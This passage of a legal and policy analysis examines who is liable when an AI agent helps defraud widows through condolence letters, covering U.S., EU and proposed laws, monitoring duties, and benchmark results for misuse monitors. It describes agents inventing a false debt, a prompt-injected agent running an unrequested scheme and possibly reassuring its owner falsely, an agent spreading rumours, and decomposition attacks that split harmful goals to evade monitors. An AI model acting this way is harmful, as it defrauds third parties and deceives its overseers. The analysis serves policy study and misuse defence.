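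| Variant | Harmful step | Yao's category | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user lies on the telephone | None, since the step is outside the log; the agent's earlier work is closest to tool use | The user |
| B | The agent invents the debt, and the user repeats it | Collaboration, first with the agent choosing the method and then with the user following its advice | The deployer or developer, and also the user if they ignored signs of a problem |
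| C | The agent starts a scheme that the account holder never requested | Drift | The developer |

The scheme is most useful in variant B, where it gives a court a reason to look beyond the person who made the calls. But under the contractor comparison, a user who gives a vague goal and never checks the work could owe less than one who supervises closely. Yao partly addresses this problem by reducing the protection of users who knowingly give an agent blanket authority. The comparison is also imperfect because a person injured by a human contractor can normally sue the contractor.

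In variant C, Yao's result is fair to the account holder, but the frolic rule does not fully justify it. That rule covers employees who pursue their own purposes, whereas software has none, and the agent was carrying out the outsider's. Even with a human employee, a frolic releases the employer without making anyone else liable, so the victims would still need to prove a defect in the product.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would have to:

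- ask for confirmation before high-risk actions
- show its sources and uncertainty
- check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal
- keep logs that nobody can secretly alter

User confirmation would not have prevented the fraud in variant B, because the user read the script and believed it. A note saying that the agent had found no record of any loan might have prevented it. Yao would let courts treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design, or shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled the logs. The developer's routine deletion of logs after 30 days could then count against the developer. American courts currently penalise deletion mainly when a company should already have expected a lawsuit.

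### Whether companies should pay without being careless

Herbosch thinks existing tort law needs only specific refinements, and that lawyers who call for a new system exaggerate how unusual AI is. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to better treatment. Herbosch does see difficulties with very complex or opaque systems, and with systems that mainly benefit people other than the company paying for them. Full liability for those systems could discourage useful products.

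Supporters of strict liability think proving fault will often be impossible in practice. Yao cites David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that advanced AI disrupts the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable rule. In the earlier example of 10,000 scripts, a careful deployer would omit a check that cost $100 per script. The victims would then bear the $1.2 million loss under negligence. Strict liability would make the deployer pay, and it could spread the cost across its customers.

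The argument is much more persuasive for variant B, where the company's own system produced the lie, than for variant A, where strict liability would make the deployer an insurer against its customers' crimes. A deployer with 100,000 customers paying $40 a month earns $48 million a year, and liability for forty frauds of this size would consume all of it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he believes claimants would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is harder to show while norms of good practice are still emerging, but Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

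His prediction fits the existing limits on strict liability, which mostly confine it to activities such as blasting. Even if he is right, claimants may not always have to explain what happened inside a model. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference would be weaker in variant B, because the false script might have come from something the user typed. The victims would therefore probably need the log.

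Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares agents to dogs and their wild relatives in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. He rates an agent by how dangerous it is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how far a responsible person controls it. Access to money makes any agent more dangerous. The Air Canada chatbot is a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had an obvious owner, while a military system is a pit bull. An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and has no identifiable owner is a wolf, and its victim has nobody to sue.

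The law of animals offers a middle course between negligence and strict liability. Traditionally, a dog's owner was strictly liable only if they knew that the dog was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal was always strictly liable. Many American states now impose strict liability for dog bites by statute. If courts applied the traditional rule for dogs to agents, a deployer would be strictly liable for an agent's deception only if it already knew that the particular agent had deceived people.

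A dog usually has one owner, however, while the condolence-letter agent has a user, a deployer and a developer, and the analogy doesn't show which of them should count as the owner. An agent that seems ownerless may also have an owner who is hard to identify. Weinstock's example of an ownerless "fox" is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. This appears to be a February 2026 incident that Yao also discusses, in which the agent's human operator later came forward. Weinstock suggests that websites could refuse entry to agents without a digital collar identifying their owner.

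### What California's AB 316 changes

AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not create a new claim or introduce strict liability. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

In variant B, the deployer could still argue that it took reasonable care, that the user should have checked the script, and that it owed the victims no duty to prevent purely financial loss. AB 316 matters less in variants A and C, because the companies would blame a human criminal, which the law allows. Yao similarly concludes that AB 316 leaves open how to allocate responsibility between user and developer.

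### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still debating the question. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. An outsider's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the company owes the victim, which would matter in a case like variant C if weak security was the defect.

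Even so, victims could not use the directive to get their money back. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss. A widow who developed a psychiatric illness because of the fraud might recover damages for the illness, but not the $30,000. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

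The 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and its rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the older national law. A claimant's lawyer therefore needs to check which national statute is in force and when the product was placed on the market.

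The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the previous European rules. The Act was written with physical goods in mind, so it is doubtful that it covers software supplied online.

### The proposals in Congress

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new regulation. This approach depends on liability law, which gives AI companies a fairly weak incentive to prevent harm when a victim has lost only money and cannot prove that anyone knew of the fraud.

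The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. Hawley compared it to a parent's right to sue the maker of a defective toy car (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Developers would have to take reasonable care over design and warnings. They would also be strictly liable for a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, including when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. The bill's definition of harm expressly includes financial injury, which would remove the main obstacle for the forty victims.

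The bill defines "deployer" more broadly than usual, as anyone who uses or operates the system, including the user. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, as the user does in variant A. They could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was a party and able to pay.

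That could defeat the federal claim against the company that ignored the day-18 alert. But a "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system, and a deployer that builds an agent around another company's model arguably does both. The victims would want to establish early that the company is a developer.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. According to Hawley's summary, reported by Roll Call, AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives a fuller account, which suggests a lower standard for developers. They would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusually low for a federal crime.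 The bill could reach a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody intended the entry, but not the condolence-letter fraud.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes furthest in removing the need to prove fault. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the widows are third parties.

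| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | The condolence-letter fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers and users who modify or intentionally misuse the system | Reasonable care for design and warnings; strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Covers financial loss, but variant A may involve no defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and those who operate agents | Recklessness for operators; for developers, apparently closer to negligence | Not covered, because nobody hacked anything |
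| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Potentially covered, if the final text includes financial loss |

Other proposals fall between these. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Paul Ohm's proposal for strict liability would exclude the widows because, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, it is limited to serious physical injuries or death connected with AI cyber incidents.

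None of these proposals was law in October 2026. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Accounts differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

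## Whether companies must watch for intent that builds up over time

Whether the deployer was careless to ignore the day-18 alert depends partly on whether it had a duty to read the alert, or to have a monitor at all. No American, English or EU law in force in December 2026 clearly requires the deployer in the condolence-letter case to watch for intent that builds up over time. The new AI statutes deal mainly with extreme risks, and tort law seldom requires a business to protect strangers from its customers.

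A deployer that monitors voluntarily doesn't necessarily take on such a duty either. Under the Restatement of Torts, someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, but that rule covers physical harm, and the widows lost only money.

### What the new AI laws require

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system professionally is a "deployer". In the condolence-letter case, the deployer would be the user's company, and the company running the agent would usually be a "provider". Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it appears dangerous. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties until December 2027. Even then, a letter-writing assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

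The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds monitoring after release, but this monitoring is meant for dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

*What Are Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the think tank Third Way, reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require incident reports and transparency reports that include risk assessments. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Its list of such risks, quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, includes a model committing "theft by false pretense" without meaningful human oversight. Variant B resembles this, but a $1.2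 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That monitoring covers what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, not what a customer is planning. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

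| Rule | Must anyone monitor use? | Reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, how the system operates | Serious incidents and risks | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | No express duty to monitor individual customers | Serious incidents | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | No | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
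| RAISE Act | No | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Only the models' capabilities and alignment | Internal progress reports to a board committee | Voluntary |

Many companies monitor customers anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among its protections for released models. Interface points out that courts look at industry practice when deciding what reasonable care requires. Widespread monitoring could therefore raise the standard for every deployer without a new statute, but only where a court finds that the deployer owed the victim a duty of care.

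### Three industries that must look at more than one act

Banks, drug distributors and therapists have stricter duties than AI companies. The table gives the American rules, using California's for therapists.

| | Banks | Drug distributors | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to suspect crime, evasion of reporting rules or activity with no apparent lawful purpose, totalling $5,000 or more | An order of unusual size, frequency or pattern | A patient's serious threat of violence against an identifiable person |
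| Period reviewed | Continuous, with no fixed limit | None fixed by law; one distributor used six months | None; the duty arises from the threat |
| Required action | Report to the Treasury, normally within 30 days | Report, then either refuse the order or investigate and clear it | Take reasonable care to protect the person |
| Protection for reporting | Immunity from civil claims | No express immunity like the banks' | Immunity for reasonable efforts to warn both the person and the police |

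The phrase "reason to suspect" matters most for AI agents. A bank can break the rule without suspecting anything if the facts in front of it should have made it suspicious, so it has much less to gain by not looking. The immunity also protects a bank from lawsuits if it reports an honest customer by mistake.

But a bank's 30-day reporting deadline would be far too long for an agent. If the deployer had detected suspicious facts on day 18, its report would have been due on day 48, long after the last victim paid. An American bank doesn't have to freeze the account in the meantime. English law has a better mechanism. A bank that reports a suspicious transaction and asks for consent to proceed must generally wait up to seven working days for the National Crime Agency's answer.

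Banks owe their reporting duty to the government. American courts have held that fraud victims cannot sue a bank for breaking it, so a similar law for deployers would not compensate the widows unless the legislature added a right to sue.

**Drug distributors.** Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler that sold opioids to pharmacies, built a system to monitor their orders and then largely ignored it. In 2009 it paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and agreed to install a compliance system. That system held an order if it pushed a pharmacy's 30-day total for a drug above the pharmacy's highest monthly total in the previous six months. Staff then had to ask the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently and review the pharmacy's whole file.

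Hundreds of times, staff neither reported a held order nor properly investigated it. They deleted some orders and reduced others so that the program would release them. When they called a pharmacy, they often accepted whatever it told them. The Drug Enforcement Administration revoked the company's registration, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017).

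An administrative judge thought that Masters needed to report an order only if staff found that the pharmacy was *likely* diverting drugs. The agency replied that suspicion requires far less evidence, and the court accepted that a held order was suspicious until someone dispelled the suspicion. Masters also argued that its program held many innocent orders. Pillard answered that this would make the company's failure even clearer, because it would mean Masters had no working system for telling innocent orders from suspicious ones.

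Under such a rule, a deployer could not justify leaving an alert unread by saying that most alerts are false. But the six-month comparison would work poorly for AI agents, because a new customer has no history to compare with and sixty varied requests have no common unit like a dose. Opioids are also dangerous enough to justify scrutiny of every order, but the same scrutiny is hard to justify for websites and letters. The more useful part is the ban on shipping a suspicious order until the distributor has cleared it.

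**Therapists.** In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they recognise, or by the standards of their profession should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. California later narrowed the duty by statute to the threats described in the table. Some states permit a warning but do not require one, and Texas's highest court has refused to impose a duty.

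British Columbia is arguing in court that an AI company has a comparable duty. The province and a school board sued OpenAI in September over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, making eight claims under California law. They allege that OpenAI flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. Sharma (2026) stresses in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company.

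The allegation is stronger than any the widows could make about an unopened alert, because it involves a decision not to report. But a win for the province would do little to help the widows, since *Tarasoff* concerns violence rather than fraud. The province's attorney general has also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Those protocols would not cover fraud either.

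### A workable duty for deployers

A legislature could combine the banks' immunity with the drug distributors' hold on suspicious orders, and add a warning to people in danger. The duty might work as follows:

1. **Holder.** The duty falls on deployers whose agents can contact strangers in bulk, make payments or enter other people's systems. A developer has the same duty for agents it runs itself. Otherwise, it only has to pass any warning signs to the deployer.
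2. **Records.** The deployer keeps requests, tool actions and the text the agent read for 90 days. An alert or complaint extends this to a year for that account.
3. **Review.** A person looks at the account within one working day of an alert based on several requests, or of a credible complaint from outside. One lawful request is never enough.
4. **Pause.** If the reviewer reasonably suspects fraud, violence or computer intrusion, the deployer holds the agent's outgoing messages and payments for up to five working days. It asks the customer for an explanation and checks the answer independently.
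5. **Refusal and report.** If the reviewer then thinks the crime more likely than not, the deployer stops the work, tells the police within 24 hours and tries to warn anyone the agent has already contacted.
6. **Protection.** A deployer that pauses or reports in good faith is immune from claims over that decision, and the customer can ask a different reviewer to reconsider it.

The deployer is best placed to take on this duty because it can see the whole account and suspend it without affecting other customers. The retention period is a compromise, but it would let a victim who consults a lawyer in the third month obtain the early requests. Interface also recommends mandatory logging of agents' decisions, although mainly to show who was in control when something went wrong.

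The standard of evidence rises with the harm a response could do to an honest customer. Reasonable suspicion is enough for a short pause, which delays an honest customer by a few days, but a police report requires more because it can cause lasting damage. Asking the customer for an explanation could alert a fraudster. Banks avoid this risk by keeping their reports secret, but a deployer has less to lose from alerting a fraudster if it has already preserved the records and stopped the letters.

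A user could still evade the duty by dividing the work among several deployers. The drug rules address a similar problem by having companies throughout the supply chain report to one agency, which can combine the reports. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes wider "know your customer" checks, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher. These checks would help a deployer recognise a banned customer who returns under another name, but would not show what the customer did with other deployers.

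### The duty applied to days 1 to 30

In variant A, a reviewer who read only the requests might reasonably clear the account, so the duty to check the explanation independently is essential. For the table, we assume that the reviewer phones several people who received letters.

| Day | What the deployer learns | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | The agent has set up a company, listed widowed homeowners and sent letters | Keep the records |
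| 18 | The monitor flags the account | Preserve the records and assign a reviewer |
| 19 | The reviewer finds no price list, client agreement or work for any client | Hold further letters and ask the user to explain |
| 20 to 22 | The user says that clients sign up by telephone, but two recipients describe demands for $30,000 and one lender confirms that there is no debt | Stop the work, tell the police and warn the other recipients |
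| 23 to 30 | Nothing further from the agent | Keep the records and answer police requests |

The first ten victims would still lose $300,000. If the agent wrote to eighteen of the later victims after day 18, as in the earlier example, holding those letters could save up to $540,000. The remaining twelve would already have their letters, so saving their $360,000 would depend on a warning reaching them before they paid. The user could also continue with the same list and a different agent, which is another reason to involve the police quickly.

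Variant B is easier for the reviewer because the script is in the log. The reviewer could ask the user for the loan documents, and an innocent user would discover there were none.

In variant C, the deployer could probably discover the hijacking by contacting the account holder once, by telephone or through another channel that the agent cannot read or answer. If the hijacked agent had access to the channel, it might reply that everything was in order.

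### Surveillance of lawful users

Nearly all the people whose requests a monitor scans will be honest. An agent's log can be far more revealing than a bank statement, because it may include draft messages to a divorce lawyer, questions about an illness and the contents of an inbox. Under the proposed duty, people could read only flagged accounts, but software would still have to scan everyone's requests to decide which accounts to flag.

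Federal law on child sexual abuse material takes a less intrusive approach. Online providers must report such material when they know of it, but the statute says they need not monitor users or search for it. A similar rule would have required nothing of the deployer in the condolence-letter case, because nobody there opened the alert. Such a rule protects privacy well but gives companies an incentive not to look for misuse.

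Compulsory monitoring could also create a constitutional problem for American prosecutors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court treated private railways' drug tests under federal rules as searches under the Fourth Amendment. A defendant could argue that a deployer required to scan logs was also searching on the government's behalf without a warrant. Banks' reports have survived constitutional challenges partly because the Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in their bank records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, and months of agent logs may be at least as intimate.

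The EU's Digital Services Act forbids authorities from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they carry or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Intermediaries include internet providers and websites that host users' posts. A deployer whose agent writes and sends letters does more than carry its customers' information, so the ban on such obligations may well not apply to that work. Its storage of customers' files is more likely to count as hosting.

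If the ban applied, the proposed duty would be hard to defend because its initial scan covers everyone. EU law allows more specific obligations, however. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found unlawful. To stay well within that principle, a lawmaker could drop the general scan and require review only after a complaint. In the condolence-letter case, this would delay any action until a widow worked out which service had written her letter.

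The Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but fraud alone doesn't qualify.

### When liability discourages looking

Monitoring creates evidence that victims can use against the company. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort claims discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A careful record may help prove reasonable care, but it also shows claimants' lawyers what the company knew and can lead to punitive damages. He thinks this disincentive matters more for AI than for most products, because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

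The same logic applies to deployers. Suppose two companies run identical agents and each has a customer like the user in variant A. One company has a monitor that raises an alert on day 18, which nobody reads, and the other has no monitor. Victims of the first company's customer can show a jury a specific warning, while victims of the second have to argue that a careful company would have built a monitor. The company with the monitor could easily end up paying more, even though it acted more responsibly by building one.

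Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve this, because it gives companies even more reason to avoid producing evidence that their model caused the harm. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. If the weights were public, victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker used that model than if the developer had hosted it and logged its use. Under negligence, choosing the riskier release without a good reason could at least count against the developer.

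Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider several penalties for developers that harm someone:

- extra damages for failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm
- extra damages for failing to employ independent investigators
- personal liability for directors and officers who had not employed such investigators before a catastrophe
- penalties, after a catastrophe, for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented it

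He doubts that these would be enough without rules requiring companies to investigate risks in advance. This is a good argument for a compulsory monitoring duty and against relying on lawsuits alone. If the law had required both companies in the example to have a monitor, the second would have broken it from the beginning. A legislature could also give deployers that completed a documented review a defence to negligence claims, and impose extra damages on those that did no review. But the defence should depend on the quality of the review, because Masters's staff also made telephone calls and accepted whatever they were told.

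Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial loss when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, and that they let juries infer carelessness from that behaviour. Both changes would help the victims in variant B. A monitoring duty would add most in variant A, where only the user lied and these changes would do little.

### Giving the agent legal duties of its own

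A different approach would make the agent itself refuse unlawful work. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article that Cullen O'Keefe co-wrote, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and require companies to design agents that obey those duties. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their user and obey the law only when that serves the user's interests. Some companies would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. The article presents the case for this requirement as strongest in government and other high-stakes work, and leaves open whether it should apply elsewhere.

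An agent that checked each act separately would approve every step in variant A, because each one is lawful. Even an agent that remembered all sixty requests might find no violation, because a human assistant who did the same work without knowing about the lie would commit no crime. Giving agents the same duties as humans therefore doesn't make them watch for intent that builds up over time.

It would help much more in variant B. Writing a false claim about a debt is itself the wrongful step, so an agent that checked whether it had evidence for the claim could stop there. In variant C, the agent would instead need to check whether the person it works for had authorised the scheme.

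O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, considers the simpler option of asking whether a human who took the same series of actions would have broken the law. He finds that this comparison fits less and less well, because agents may soon deal with hundreds of people at once, erase their own memory or delegate work to copies of themselves. Actual duties would let courts develop rules for agents, including rules about mental states and about when to treat several copies of a model as one actor.

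Those rules would be needed to deal with intent that builds up across tasks. If one copy of the agent compiles the list and another, with no memory of it, writes the letters, neither copy has a record of both tasks, but the deployer's log does. A legislature would also have to decide how much suspicion should require an agent to refuse, the same choice it faces when writing a duty for deployers.

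An agent with access to the earlier requests could still do some of the checking before any employee read a private log. Before sending the first letters, it might ask about the company's services, prices and clients. An honest firm could answer easily. The user in variant A could invent an answer, but a reviewer could then check the false statement in the log.

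## What monitoring can detect, and at what cost

Reasonable care requires only feasible precautions. If a court decided that the deployer in the condolence-letter case had a duty to watch for intent that builds up over time, it would then have to consider how much such monitoring can detect, what it costs, and how much it burdens honest customers.

### One request, one session or a whole account

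A monitor is a separate system, usually another AI model, that reads what passes between a user and an agent and flags anything that looks harmful. A monitor that reads single requests would have no reason to flag "write a condolence letter". One that reads a whole session (one continuous conversation) might detect that the agent listed widowed homeowners and then wrote to them. Only a monitor that reads the account's whole history could detect that sixty requests over a month never included a price list or any work for a client.

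In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared these approaches on 336 scenarios, some harmful and some not. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the harmful ones. Their own monitor caught 75.0 percent. It keeps a checklist for each user, based on experts' lists of the components of known schemes, and marks each component the agent produces in any session.

The checklist works best when the components are unusual, such as a copy of another company's login page. But in variant A, an honest bereavement service would match the same checklist items as the fraudster. The monitor also misses any scheme that nobody has listed in advance. Isak and Dressman tested it on only two kinds of harm, phishing and an incendiary weapon.

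*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a simpler method, which keeps each user's most suspicious prompts in the monitor's view. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method raised one monitor's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but another's only from 0.76 to 0.79.

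Reading whole histories can also spare honest users some false alarms. Suppose a monitor judges each request separately and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. An honest customer who sends sixty requests has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't independent, because the same few customers with unusual businesses would trigger false alarms repeatedly. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the company also states whether it applies to requests, sessions or accounts.

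### The harm window

An alert helps victims only if it comes before the harm is complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore measures both whether and when monitors raise an alert. Its "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that accomplishes the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending a phishing email, to message 68, when it sends out the stolen data.

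The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. They cover prompt injection, as in variant C, and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests. The typical window is ten messages for decomposition but only two for injection, so a human reviewer would almost always be too late to stop an injected action unless the deployer automatically held it first.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four, all running on Gemma 4. Each figure is the monitor's best result while wrongly flagging at most 10 percent of harmless conversations.

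| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: caught | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation; what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
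| Suspicious quotations that another model picks out | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor in the second row failed on injection because it wrongly flagged at least 63 percent of the harmless transcripts, which also contain the planted instruction even though the agent ignores it. A deployer worried about variant C should therefore base its monitor's flags on what the agent does rather than on how alarming the surrounding text looks.

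Most of the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were raised during preparation, such as drafting a forged document or profiling a private individual from public pages. Honest people do some of these things too, so early flags would be a serious fault in a monitor that automatically stops the agent, but a much less serious one if a flag only leads an employee to review the account. In the condolence-letter case, the victims needed an early flag on the list of widows.

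The detection rates are a poor guide to variant A. The benchmark's agents complete the harm themselves, but in variant A the user tells the lie by telephone, so the log may contain no harm window. The rates apply better to variant B, because the harm window opens when the agent writes the false claim.

The tests were also easier than real use in some respects. Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. When the threshold was set in advance, as a deployer would have to set it, the share of decomposition attacks first flagged in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's action flagged between 28 and 48 percent of conversations in which the agent had refused the first harmful step. A deployer that treated every flag from these monitors as evidence of harm would often be wrong about what its agent had done.

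The 10 percent limit on false positives is the biggest obstacle to using these results. When Pramod and colleagues lowered it to 2 percent, five of the six main results for Gemma 4 had no usable setting.

### What AI companies do at the account level

Large AI companies already look beyond single conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for accounts the company considers higher risk, its newer Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests and its monitors receive more context. The company also warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

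A developer can sometimes track an individual user of another company's service. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build on its models, recommends that they attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each end user's requests. OpenAI can then block one user without cutting off the deployer. If the deployer in the condolence-letter case sent such identifiers, the developer could in principle link the sixty requests to one customer and block only that customer, which would weaken its argument that it can act only against all the deployer's customers at once.

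However, the identifiers are optional, and OpenAI describes currently using them against suspicious biological or chemical activity, not fraud. OpenAI also cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block could permanently shut an honest person out of that service.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that the company relies partly on human investigators, who follow up leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Outside leads matter most in variant A, where a bank or a widow may know about the lie long before the deployer does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that include a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people. A deployer would therefore struggle to argue that account-level investigation is feasible only for hacking and weapons, although a small company could fairly say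 that it lacks Anthropic's resources.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often companies punish the wrong people. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and granted about 1,700, or 3.3 percent. This is not a false positive rate, because some innocent users never appeal, some guilty ones do, and Anthropic decides the appeals itself.

### Why most alerts are wrong

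Suppose a deployer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9 percent of its 10,089 alerts are right. The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are right = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of accounts that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Because h is only 0.0001, even a small f produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

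The table uses an assumed cost of $20 per review. The first row is based roughly on the benchmark's rates for conversations, on the assumption that they also hold for accounts.

| Harmful accounts caught | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share right | Total review cost | Cost per harmful account found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 100,085 | 0.1% | $2,001,700 | About $21,100 |
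| 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | $201,780 | About $2,240 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 190 | 47% | $3,800 | About $42 |

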